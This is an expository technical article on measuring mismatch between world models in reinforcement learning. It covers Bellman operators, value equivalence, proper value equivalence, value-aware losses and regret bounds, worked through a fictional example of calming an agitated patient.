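# Value equivalence and regret as measures of mismatch between world models

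## Two models of one world and a utility stated in one of them

A world model describes which states a thing can be in and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Most parts of the world can be described by several models. One model of a hospital patient might track only whether the patient is calm, while another might also track whether the patient is awake enough to hold a conversation. Both can be accurate. The difference between two models can be measured by comparing their predictions, or by comparing the values and choices that follow from them. Value equivalence, value error and regret all compare values and choices. Two models are value equivalent if a chosen set of value calculations comes out the same in both. Value error is the gap between their values for the same course of action, and regret is the value lost in one model by following the plan that is best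 according to the other.

These measures come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act well from rewards. The term "world model" is now used well beyond that field. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a narrow sense, in which a world model predicts the effects of actions, from a broad sense that covers anything that predicts or generates future states, including video generators. Value and regret require the narrow sense because they apply only when an agent has actions to choose between.

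### Decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually treats a decision problem as a Markov decision process. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives it six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a,s′) for each such transition, a discount factor γ, and a probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

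The world model consists of the states and transition probabilities. Some papers, including *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020), also include the reward. It is better to keep the reward separate here, because people can agree completely about what a drug does and disagree about how good the result is.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action, or a set of odds over actions, for every state. Its value function is the expected total reward from each state onwards if someone follows that policy:

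v(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps counts for 0.86 today. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, also interprets discounting as assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at the next step.

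Nobody has to add up the infinite series directly. The Bellman operator is a one-step calculation that takes any guess v about later value and returns the expected reward plus the discounted later value:

(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) ( r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) )

A policy's Bellman operator updates a guess at the value of each state. For each action the policy might take and each state that might follow, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted guess for the next state, then averages these sums by probability. When the discount factor γ is below 1, applying the operator repeatedly leads to the policy's true value function from any starting guess. Each combination of policy and model has its own operator, so comparing operators for the same policy is a convenient way to look for disagreement between models.

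### The patient

In an example with fictional numbers, carers can either talk to an agitated patient or give a sedative. The fine model has three states: calm and alert, calm but sedated, and agitated. Talking makes the patient calm and alert with probability 0.7, and the sedative makes the patient calm but sedated with probability 0.9. In either case, the patient otherwise stays agitated. The coarse model merges the two calm states into one state, "calm".

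Someone has written down a utility, a number for how good each outcome is, using the coarse model's vocabulary. Calm gets 1 and agitated gets 0. There is a single decision, and the reward is the utility of the state that follows it. With nothing afterwards, the guess about later value is 0, and one Bellman step for the policy "sedate" gives

0.9 × (1 + γ × 0) + 0.1 × (0 + γ × 0) = 0.9.

The same step for "talk" gives 0.7, so the coarse plan is to sedate. (In a one-step problem the utility could just as well enter as the guess: set every reward to 0 and γ to 1, let v be the utility, and the answer is again 0.9.)

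A small variation on the example shows how the discount factor enters the calculation. Suppose the carers can repeat the sedative for as long as the patient stays agitated, the process ends once the patient is calm, and γ is 0.9. Using the first answer, 0.9, as the estimated value of "agitated" gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981, and further rounds settle near 0.989. Repeated talking settles near 0.959, so sedating still has the higher value. The rest of the patient example uses the single decision, with values of 0.9 for sedating and 0.7 for talking.

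### How the two models fit together

The abstraction map, φ, sends each fine state to its coarse state. It sends both calm states to "calm" and the agitated state to "agitated". A cell is the set of fine states that share a coarse state (Abel calls this a "cluster"), so the cell for "calm" has two members and the cell for "agitated" has one.

One model refines another if every state of the coarser model is a union of states of the finer one and the transition probabilities agree. They agree if, from any fine state and under any action, the probabilities of reaching the fine states that make up a coarse state add up to the coarse model's probability of reaching that coarse state. From agitated, the sedative leads to the two calm states with probabilities 0 and 0.9, and the coarse model gives calm a probability of 0.9. Talking leads to them with probabilities 0.7 and 0, and the coarse model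 gives calm 0.7. If a calm patient stays in the same condition, the sums agree there too.

Sedated and alert patients become agitated at the same rate in this example, but they need not. If sedated patients woke up agitated 30% of the time and alert ones relapsed 10% of the time, no single probability for "calm to agitated" would be correct for both. A modeller would have to weight the two kinds of patient in the cell, as Abel's general definition of an abstract decision process allows, and equal weights would give 20%, which is wrong for every patient. The example is designed to avoid this problem. Its coarse model contains no false probability, so any fault in it must come from what it leaves out.

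Abel also describes a stricter kind of abstraction, from earlier work by Li and colleagues, which merges states only if both their rewards and their transitions match. Refinement leaves rewards out because a person might want to reconsider whether the two calm states deserve the same reward.

### One stated utility, two ways to extend it

The coarse utility assigns a value to "calm" but not to "calm but sedated". The simplest fix is to give each fine state s the utility of its coarse state φ(s). This pulled-back utility, u(φ(s)), is therefore constant within every cell.

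*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed this kind of composition for an agent that replaces its model of the world while its goal still refers to the old one. In its example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five. A program searched for the map that best matched the two models' behaviour, and the translated utility gave 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to everything else. The map was probabilistic and split the new middle position about evenly between two of the old ones. The patient's map is simpler, because every fine state belongs to exactly one coarse state.

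A refined utility may take different values within a cell. It could be the utility a person would endorse after learning that the sedative calms the patient by making them too drowsy to talk. Here the refined utility is 1 if the patient is calm and alert, 0.4 if calm but sedated, and 0 if agitated.

| Fine state | Coarse state | Probability after talking | Probability after sedating | Pulled-back utility | Refined utility |
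|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and alert | Calm | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm but sedated | Calm | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Agitated | Agitated | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the refined utility, talking is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and sedating is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the better plan changes from sedating to talking. Talking is still better for any value of sedated calm below 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A carer who thinks sedated calm is only slightly worse than real calm would still sedate, and the coarse utility doesn't show whether its author values sedated calm above or below that threshold.

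### Scoring predictions and scoring decisions

Two standard measures compare predictions. For a true distribution p and a model's distribution q over the same outcomes:

- Total variation is ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ), the average penalty, in log probability, for forecasting with q when p is true.

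KL divergence is the more familiar of the two in machine learning because the usual way to fit a model, maximum likelihood, amounts to minimising it on the data.

Neither total variation nor KL divergence takes into account which plan a model leads to. Suppose the true chance that talking works is 0.7, but one coarse model puts it at 0.45 and another at 0.95. Both correctly put the sedative's chance of working at 0.9. The total variation for talking is 0.25 in each case. The pessimistic model still leads to the sedative, which is the best plan by the coarse utility, but the optimistic one leads to talking, which loses 0.2 of expected coarse utility. KL divergence rates the optimistic model as worse (0.32 against 0.13, using natural logarithms), but only because it penalizes overconfidence. If the sedative worked 97% of the time, neither error would change the plan, and both KL figures would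 stay the same.

A decision-weighted measure counts an error by its effect on values or choices. The argument for it is that most details don't affect any choice anyone will make. In Abel's example, someone walks down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end, and only their position along the hall matters. A model with limited capacity that uses it to represent side-to-side position has less left for the rest. Grimm and colleagues proved that a version of this problem can occur with maximum likelihood. It can select a model whose value calculations are only approximately right for the intended use, even when another model in the class gets them exactly right.

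Accuracy is still a sensible goal. For a single decision with utilities between 0 and 1, two models' values for an action differ by at most the total variation between their predictions. The guarantee is weak over long horizons. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) bounds the value error for the policy that collected the data by √2 γ R √ε / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest single reward and ε is the average KL divergence. Even with ε as small as 0.0001, the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 140 R. If rewards are never negative, total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 R, so the bound gives no information about the error.

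Experiments suggest that better predictions do not always lead to better performance. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, after finding that the likelihood of one-step predictions does not always track performance on the task. *World-in-World* (2025) tested visual world models by letting agents use them to act, and found that good-looking predictions did not guarantee success.

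*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) clearly demonstrates that a model's total prediction error can be a poor guide to success at a task. In its small grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six are relevant to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as a colour. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the six relevant numbers. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% had success rates of 97% and 37%.

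Some of that result follows from the design. The planner looked up the value of predicted states using only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the other six could not affect its decision. The experiment also gives a sense of how badly total error can mislead. In its second task, the colour determines which of two goals is the right one, and the wrong goal becomes a hazard. An error in the colour that was harmless in the first task now matters, and the ranking of the models reverses, although their total errors have not changed. Which errors are relevant therefore depends on the task. Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate the relevance weights from a learned model, without success.

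So a decision-weighted measure needs someone to supply the values. (Turning one into a training target brings difficulties of its own: Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that common value-based training losses do not always recover the correct model.)

In the patient example, the difficulty is this dependence on supplied values. Total variation on the fine states detects the merger of the two calm states. If the coarse model's 0.9 for "calm" after the sedative is split evenly between alert and sedated, the prediction is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, against a truth of 0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the total variation is 0.45. But a fine model that divided calm patients by the colour of their bedsheets, in a ward where every sheet is white, would produce the same 0.45. A decision-weighted measure has the advantage that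 it can ignore bedsheet colour, but it needs a utility to distinguish bedsheet colour from sedation. If the only stated utility is the coarse one, which gives every calm patient a 1, what can such a measure detect?

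## Value equivalence: when two models count as the same

Value equivalence is a yes-or-no relation. Grimm and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with a simple argument: a planner has reason to distinguish between two models only if they differ on the policies and functions it will apply them to. Those policies and functions make up the test set. If Π is a set of policies and V is a set of functions that give every state a number, two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and V when

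T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V,

where T_π and T̃_π are the two models' Bellman operators for π. The equality has to hold at every state.

Each function in V serves as a guess about later value. It can be a utility, the value function of some policy, or a function that is 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. The definition does not specify which functions belong in V, and two models can be equivalent for one choice of V but not for another.

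In the patient example, we use the utility as v from here on, so the Bellman update for "sedate" at the agitated state equals the expected utility after the sedative.

### Two models of one sedative

Suppose a rival fine model differs from the true one only in what it predicts when carers sedate an agitated patient. In the true model the patient becomes calm but sedated, while in the rival the patient becomes calm and alert.

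| Model | Calm and alert | Calm but sedated | Agitated | Expected coarse utility | Expected refined utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Rival | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two models' predictions are very far apart, with a total variation distance of 0.9 out of a possible 1. But any function that is constant within cells, with value x for both calm states and y for agitated, has an expected value of 0.9x + 0.1y after the sedative in both models. The models are therefore value equivalent for both policies and every such function, including the coarse utility.

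The two models differ under the refined utility. Sedating has an expected value of 0.36 in the true model and 0.9 in the rival. The gap of 0.54 is the 0.9 probability that the models assign to different outcomes, multiplied by the 0.6 by which alert exceeds sedated in refined utility. A carer who held the refined utility and trusted the rival model would sedate, expecting 0.9 from sedating and 0.7 from talking. The next section covers regret, which measures the expected utility lost through that mistake.

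### Why a larger test set leaves fewer models

Each pair of a policy and a function adds one equation per state, and a model belongs to the equivalence class only if it satisfies all of them. Adding a pair can therefore shrink the class but never enlarge it. The true model satisfies every equation, so if it is among the candidates, it stays in the class no matter how many pairs are added.

Some functions can be added to V without shrinking the class of equivalent models. Suppose two models have the same rewards and agree on the functions v₁ and v₂. The expected value of 2v₁ + 3v₂ is twice the first expectation plus three times the second, so the models must agree on that function as well. The same is true of every weighted sum of functions in V. The span of V is the set of all such sums, and a new function shrinks the class only if it lies outside the span. For instance, a utility of 50 for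 calm and −10 for agitated is 60 times the coarse utility minus 10 times the constant function 1, so two models that agree on the coarse utility also agree on this utility.

If the models' rewards can differ, this argument needs an extra condition, which the published proof leaves out. An error in the reward can cancel an error in the transitions for a function v but not for 2v. Including the function that is 0 everywhere in V is enough to fix this, because its update is the expected reward alone.

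Similarly, checking one policy per action, the policy that always takes that action, is enough to cover all policies. A policy affects the update at a state only through the probability it gives each action there. So if two models agree for "always talk" and "always sedate", they also agree for a policy that flips a coin between the two and for one that talks in some states and sedates in others.

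If V contains every function, only the true transition table passes the test. One function in V is 1 for calm but sedated and 0 for every other state, so its expected value after an action is the probability of reaching that state. Testing one such function for each state therefore compares the two transition tables entry by entry. Every function is a weighted sum of these, so testing this finite list is equivalent to testing all of V. Grimm and colleagues conclude that when the test set includes all policies and all functions, the class contains only the true model, or is empty if the true model was not among the candidates. The class is therefore empty for an agent whose model is too small to represent its world.

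### Counting what the test set leaves open

We can measure the size of the class by its dimension, the number of parameters that can still vary. The patient's transition table has six rows, one for each combination of the three states and two actions. Each row holds three probabilities that add up to 1, so two are free, and the table has 12 free parameters.

For a world with |S| states and |A| actions, and a test set of m policies and k functions with no redundancy among them, Grimm and colleagues prove that the number of parameters left is at most

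|S| ( |S||A| − mk ).

When the test set contains both of the patient's pure policies, this is 3(6 − 2k), which equals 12, 6 and 0 for k = 1, 2 and 3.

The count k includes the constant function. Every transition table passes that function's test because the probabilities in each row add up to 1, so 12 parameters remain at k = 1. The bound is loose for a test set that omits the constant function, so it is best always to count it. Adding the function that is 1 for calm and 0 for agitated brings k to 2. This fixes one number in each row, the total probability of calm, and leaves 6 parameters.

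Those 6 are the ways in which calm splits into alert and sedated, one split for each state and action. When carers sedate an agitated patient, for example, every row of the form

(x, 0.9 − x, 0.1), with x between 0 and 0.9,

passes the test. The true model has x = 0 and the rival has x = 0.9. Geometrically, the possible rows form a triangle, the test on "calm" cuts it down to a line segment, and one more test cuts the segment down to a point. The refined utility can serve as that last test. Its expected value along the segment is 0.36 + 0.6x, which equals the true 0.36 only at x = 0. The same happens in the other five rows, so this single extra function takes the count from 6 to 0.

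The problem can be much larger than in the patient example, where only one cell has more than one member. With 100 fine states, 10 cells and two actions, the full table has 19,800 free parameters. Testing every function that is constant within cells can leave up to 18,000 of them undetermined.

Values can fail to determine a model without any coarse utility being involved. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a maze with one goal, where the best achievable value of a square is γ to the power of its distance from the goal. If two squares are equally far away, the values do not determine which of them a move leads to. (Values for enough different goals do, as a later section explains.)

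### Where the test set comes from

Value equivalence is meant to let a model leave things out, so we wouldn't want to test all functions. Grimm and colleagues suggest two ways to choose a smaller set.

One way to choose which value functions to compare models on is to look at what the agent can represent. Suppose it groups states into clusters and can only represent value functions that are constant within each cluster. It can't distinguish two models with the same transition probabilities between clusters. To check whether models are equivalent in this sense, it is enough to test one function per cluster, equal to 1 inside the cluster and 0 outside. Similarly, a carer who thinks only in terms of calm and agitated has no use for a model that correctly distinguishes states within either category.

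The other is to look at the problem. A planner starts from a guess at the value function and updates it repeatedly, and only the functions in that sequence matter. Sometimes they all belong to a small set, as in the paper's example with three states. From state 1, two actions lead to states 1, 2 and 3 with different probabilities. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, and every arrival in state 1 earns a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 have the same value under any policy, so if the first guess gives them equal values, every later one does too. A model for this problem therefore needs the right probability of staying in state 1, but it can divide the remaining probability between states 2 and 3 in any way.

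### Proper value equivalence

The choice of functions remained the weak point of the 2020 definition. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, found a way to do without it. Instead of comparing one Bellman update, they compare the results of k updates in a row. As k grows, the starting function matters less and less, and in the limit every starting function leads to the value function of the policy. Two models are proper value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π if

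v_π = ṽ_π for every policy π in Π,

so that each policy has the same value function in both. Only the policies remain to be chosen.

Proper value equivalence can also be checked in one step. For each policy π in Π, the other model's Bellman operator for π must leave the true value function of π unchanged. Because this condition involves only one function per policy, many models can satisfy it even when Π contains every policy. Ordinary value equivalence, with all functions included, is stricter because the models must agree on every function for each policy.

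A model can pass this test even if it gets every transition wrong. The proofs in the paper use a ring of states with only one action, and two states are enough to show the idea. In the true model, the process alternates between the states, leaving state 1 earns a reward of 1, leaving state 2 earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The values of the two states are about 5.26 and 4.74. In the other model, the process never moves, and each step gives a reward of 0.526 in state 1 or 0.474 in state 2. Over an infinite future, these discounted rewards also add up to about 5.26 and 4.74, so comparing values cannot distinguish the two models. In a simulated building with four rooms, Grimm and colleagues likewise obtained a proper value equivalent model in which the agent often moves diagonally, which the real environment does not allow.

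These models are good enough for optimal planning if Π contains every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that picks a single action in each state. Suppose the best policy in the model were not the best in the true environment. Some other deterministic policy would then have a higher true value in at least one state. Both policies have the same values in the model as in the environment, so the other policy would also have a higher value in the model, which is impossible if the first policy is the best there. The guarantee fails if Π leaves out even one deterministic policy, since that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might give it too low a value.

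Value equivalence is relative to a particular reward. Under the coarse utility, each action has the same value in the true and rival models, so the models are proper value equivalent for the patient's single decision, and planning with either gives the best plan by that utility. Under the refined utility, sedating has a different value in each model, so they are no longer equivalent.

The 2021 paper also proves that a model can be wrong about irrelevant features and still be proper value equivalent to the true one. Suppose each state is a pair (x, y), and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x. If we alter the model so that x moves exactly as before but y always jumps to some fixed y₀, the expected values at the next step don't change, because the value functions ignore y. The old value functions therefore still satisfy the Bellman equations, so the altered model is proper value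 equivalent to the true one. Each choice of y₀ gives a different altered model. Ordinary value equivalence would rule out at least one of them, because the function that is 1 whenever y differs from y₀ and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 0 in the altered model, which is right only if y really does always become y₀.

The authors describe y as something like the background of an image, which a model can get wrong without affecting the plan. In the ward, y might be the colour of the bedsheets. A model in which every sheet turns blue after each treatment would still count as value equivalent. Alertness is just as irrelevant to the patient's single decision when that decision is judged by the coarse utility.

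The condition is narrower than the image example suggests, because it covers the policies as well as the reward. Over several decisions, the value of a policy of sedating agitated patients with blue sheets and talking to those with white sheets depends on sheet colour, even if the reward does not. If Π includes that policy, the proposition no longer applies to colour. This cannot happen with a single decision, because no later choice depends on the patient's resulting state.

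### From a relation to a loss

Learned models are seldom exactly equivalent to the truth, so training needs a score that can be small without being zero. The 2020 paper adds up the disagreements over the test set:

loss = Σ_π Σ_v ‖ T_π v − T̃_π v ‖,

where ‖·‖ measures the size of the difference across states. For proper value equivalence, the 2021 version compares each true value function v_π with the result of applying the model's operator to it k times.

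At the agitated state, where the decision is made, the loss for the rival model of the sedative has four terms, one for each pairing of the two pure policies with the coarse and refined utilities. Three terms are 0 and the fourth is 0.54. Adding a third utility that gives sedated calm 0.7 increases the loss by 0.27. This utility is the average of the other two, so it lies within their span and does not change which models are equivalent. Whether the loss is zero depends only on the span, but the size of a nonzero loss also depends on how many functions are in the test set and how large their values are, so 0.54 is not a fixed distance between the models.

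Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues developed before the 2020 paper, uses the worst case instead of the sum. For a given state and action, the error is

sup over v in V of | Σₛ′ ( p(s′|s,a) − p̃(s′|s,a) ) v(s′) |,

the largest gap in expected value that any function in V produces. The reason for taking the worst case is practical. The function that matters is the planner's value function, and nobody knows it while the model is still being learned. If it happened to be constant, then any model at all would do, as *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. That corresponds to k = 1 in the dimension count, with all 12 of the patient's parameters still free.

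The worst case depends heavily on the class of functions. For the rival model it is 0 over functions constant within cells, and 0.9 over all functions with values between 0 and 1, which is the total variation again. An intermediate choice is to set a distance between each pair of states and allow only functions whose values at the two states differ by no more than that distance. The worst case is then the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability multiplied by distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another. If the states "calm and alert" and "calm but sedated" are a distance d apart, the rival's error is 0.9d, or 0.54 when d = 0.6. The modeller still has to choose d, and Zhu and colleagues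 list a badly chosen distance among the things that can make such methods fail.

Finding the worst case is manageable when the value functions are linear but difficult when they are neural networks. According to *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a later version, iterative value-aware model learning, avoids this difficulty by testing the model only on the current estimate of the value function, which changes as training goes on.

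MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, is trained in a similar way. Its loss compares the values and rewards predicted by its model with those from real play. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing this loss also reduces the proper value equivalence loss for the current policy. The guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies, so they tried adding the value functions of earlier policies to MuZero's training. This slightly improved performance across 57 Atari games.

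### Small models trained on values or on predictions

A version of the three-state problem from the 2020 paper shows how maximum likelihood can lead to the wrong plan when a model is too small to get everything right. From state 1, action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while action b leads to them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Staying in state 1 earns the most, so a is the better action. But every available model gives states 1 and 3 equal probability.

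| | Action a | Action b | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value equivalence loss | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

Maximum likelihood matches the 0.4 for state 2 and splits the remainder, which makes action a look worse than action b. The value equivalence loss, with a test function of 1 for state 1 and 0 for the others, brings the probability of staying as close to 0.6 as the restriction allows. The resulting model predicts the outcome of action a less accurately, with a total variation of 0.5 from the truth against 0.3 for maximum likelihood, but planning with it still gives the right plan.

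Grimm and colleagues then ran the comparison on three standard problems:

- In four rooms, an agent crosses a small building of 68 squares to reach a rewarding corner, and one move in ten goes in the wrong direction.
- In catch, a paddle has to meet a falling ball, which gives 250 states.
- In cart-pole, a cart moves to keep a pole upright, and the states are continuous.

In each problem, a policy that acted at random collected a million transitions. The researchers fitted a model to them, planned with it, and measured how well the resulting policy performed in the true environment. To limit the models in the first two problems, they forced every state's predictions to be mixtures of a small number of shared distributions. In cart-pole, they restricted the layers of a neural network in a similar way and compared the value loss with squared error in the predicted next state.

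In one set of experiments, on four rooms and catch, the test functions were the value functions of randomly generated policies. Models trained on values led to better policies than models trained by maximum likelihood at every setting shown, and the advantage was greatest for the most restricted models. This comparison somewhat favours the value loss, because the value functions were computed exactly and a working agent would have to estimate them. A second set of experiments is more convincing because its test functions, which were clusters of states or randomly initialised neural networks, contain no information about the task. Training on values still did better in most comparisons, by a wide margin in some.

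Hu and Xu (2026) applied the principle on a larger scale in *VPFlow*, training a planner for simulated movement and manipulation tasks in which an agent must reach a given goal. Its world model is trained only on how far each predicted state is from the goal in time, so it can predict the wrong state without penalty if that state is as far from the goal as the correct one. Across 17 datasets, the planner's average success rate was 63.2%, against 32.9% for the strongest comparable method without a world model. The world model's errors in predicting the next internal state were orders of magnitude larger than those of a version trained to predict states. Adding state prediction to the training reduced these errors but also lowered the success rate.

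### A bias towards certainty

The formulas above use exact expected values, but training uses samples. The usual losses take one next state from the data and one from the model, and square the difference between their values. On average, this sampled loss equals the squared error in expected value plus the variance of the values the model predicts, apart from a term that does not depend on the model. A model can therefore lower its loss by predicting values that vary less than the true ones. This is why such losses do not always recover the correct model, as Voelcker and colleagues found. They call these losses uncalibrated, meaning that a wrong model can score better than a correct one.

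The effect on the patient would be severe. Let q be the model's probability that the sedative works, and use the coarse utility. The sampled values differ when one patient is calm and the other agitated, so the expected loss is

0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q.

The correct model, with q = 0.9, has a loss of 0.18. A model in which the sedative always works has a loss of 0.1, the lowest possible. For talking, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is also lowest at q = 1. Minimising the loss would produce a model in which both treatments always work, and the coarse utility would no longer favour either treatment.

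Voelcker and colleagues propose a correction that draws at least two next states from the model, uses them to estimate the variance of the predicted values, and subtracts that variance. The minimum then moves back to 0.9 for the sedative and 0.7 for talking. This is possible because a model can generate any number of samples, whereas the real environment usually provides only one.

A random environment does not cause this fault unless the model is also random. A deterministic model, such as MuZero's original one, has no variance to reduce. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, when the states form a continuum and the value function is continuous, some deterministic model always has the correct expected value one step ahead, even in a random environment. It moves to a state whose value equals the average. The theorem does not apply to the patient's three states, since none has a coarse utility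 of 0.9, the average for a treatment that works 90% of the time. On a continuous scale of calmness, the model could send every sedated patient to a point worth 0.9, even if no real patient ends up there.

In tests on small, randomly generated decision problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. Correcting a loss like MuZero's clearly improved performance on simulated humanoid bodies and made less difference on simulated dogs. Losses of that type also train the value function, where part of the bias remains after the correction, so the authors recommend training the value function separately.

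Minimising even a perfectly calibrated loss makes a model accurate only on the tested functions. When the coarse utility is the test function, every model of the form (x, 0.9 − x, 0.1) minimises the corrected loss.

### One state space and a test set chosen in advance

Value equivalence compares two Bellman operators on the same functions, so both models need the same states. Grimm and colleagues assume the agent already has a well-defined set of states, and they leave open how value equivalence might help choose one. The two sedative models above meet this requirement because both are fine models, but the patient's original pair doesn't, because the coarse model has two states and the refined utility needs three. The coarse model therefore has no expected refined utility to compare with 0.36.

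One remedy is to expand the coarse model by assuming some split of "calm" into alert and sedated. An even split gives the sedative an expected refined utility of 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.63, which is 0.27 too high. The gap is 0.54 if we assume that all calm patients are alert, and 0 if we assume that all are sedated. The coarse model is the same in each case, so the gap measures the assumed split. The alternative is to test only functions that are constant within cells, the only ones the coarse model can evaluate. The two models agree on all of these because the fine model refines the coarse one.

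The definition also requires someone to fix the test set before comparing the models. An engineer with a settled reward can do that. A carer whose utility is defined only over calm and agitated can supply only functions of those two states. Adding the refined utility to the test set would immediately separate the true model from the rival, but the carer cannot supply that utility until they learn what the sedative does and so know about the distinction.

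## Regret: the cost of planning with the wrong model

A carer who has the refined utility and plans with the rival model will sedate the patient. In the true model, talking is worth 0.7 and sedating is worth 0.36, so the carer loses 0.34 by sedating instead of talking. This loss is the regret of the rival model in the true one.

For the general definition, let J_N(π) be the expected value of policy π in model N, averaged over the starting states, and let π_M be a policy that is optimal in model M. Then

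regret of M in N = max_π J_N(π) − J_N(π_M).

Both values are calculated in N, and M is used only to choose the plan, so the plan's value in M doesn't enter the calculation. N is usually the real environment or the most detailed model available. Regret is never negative, because no policy can do better in N than the best policy for N.

The definition assumes that people can carry out M's plan in N. They can always carry out a coarse model's plan in a finer model. If the plan prescribes something for "calm" patients, carers can do it for both alert and sedated ones. But a plan that treats alert and sedated patients differently can't be carried out in the coarse model, which represents both as "calm". This doesn't affect the patient example, where carers make only one decision, while the patient is agitated.

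### Four kinds of agreement

Two models with the same reward can agree in four ways. From strongest to weakest, they can have the same predictions, the same value for every policy, the same ranking of policies, or the same optimal policies. Each implies the next, because predictions and rewards together determine the values, the values determine the ranking, and the ranking determines the optimal policies. If the two models have the same optimal policies, a policy that is optimal in one has zero regret in the other.

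The implications do not hold in reverse. Under the coarse utility, each treatment has the same value in the true model as in the rival, although their predictions for the sedative are far apart. A model that puts the sedative's success rate at 0.97 instead of 0.9 gets the sedative's value wrong but still ranks it above talking. With a third option, a model can even get the ranking wrong and still pick the best option. Suppose the carers can also wait, and 20% of agitated patients calm down by themselves. A model that puts this figure at 80% wrongly ranks waiting above talking, but it still ranks sedating first.

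Zero regret is weaker than any of these. M's plan only has to be one of the optimal policies in N.

### From prediction error to regret

Let ε be the largest value error over all policies, meaning the largest gap between J_M(π) and J_N(π). The regret of M in N is at most 2ε. To see why, add and subtract M's values for the two policies involved:

J_N(π_N) − J_N(π_M) = [ J_N(π_N) − J_M(π_N) ] + [ J_M(π_N) − J_M(π_M) ] + [ J_M(π_M) − J_N(π_M) ].

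The outer brackets are value errors, so each is at most ε. The middle bracket cannot be positive because π_M is the best policy in M.

For the carer with the rival model, the first bracket is 0 because the model gives talking the right value, the second is −0.2 because it rates sedating 0.2 above talking, and the third is 0.54 because it overvalues sedating by that amount. The three add up to 0.34. The bound is 2 × 0.54 = 1.08, which is more than the whole range of the utility. Regret reaches the bound only if a model undervalues the best policy by ε, overvalues another by ε, and gives the two equal value.

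Work on robot planning uses the same argument when a planner chooses from a list of candidate plans. *World Action Planner* (2026) adds a term to the bound because a separate agent ranks the candidates and can rank them wrongly even when the predictions are right.

The simulation lemma bounds ε in turn. Suppose that, for every state and action, the total variation between the two models' predictions of the next state is at most δ, and that every reward lies between 0 and R. Then the two models' values for any policy differ by at most

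δR / (1 − γ)².

The proof compares one Bellman step in each model. Let D be the largest gap between the models' values for the policy at any state. Part of the gap arises because the models give the next states different probabilities. The reward on arrival plus all discounted later reward lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so moving probability δ from one state to another changes the expected value by at most δR/(1 − γ). The rest arises because the models assign different values to the next states. These values differ by at most D, and discounting reduces the difference to at most γD. So D ≤ δR/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

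With γ = 0.9 and a prediction error of 0.01 everywhere, values can be wrong by up to R, out of a possible total of 10R. With γ = 0.99 and the same prediction error, values can be wrong by up to 100R, the entire possible total.

Actual errors are often much smaller than the simulation lemma's bound. In the variation where carers repeat the sedative until it works, with γ = 0.9, the value of that policy is 0.989. A model that puts the sedative's success rate at 0.8 instead of 0.9 gives a value of 0.976, an error of 0.013, while the bound is 10. The bound has to cover cases where reaching the wrong state means losing ten units of future reward, whereas here a failed dose loses about 0.12 because the carers can try again.

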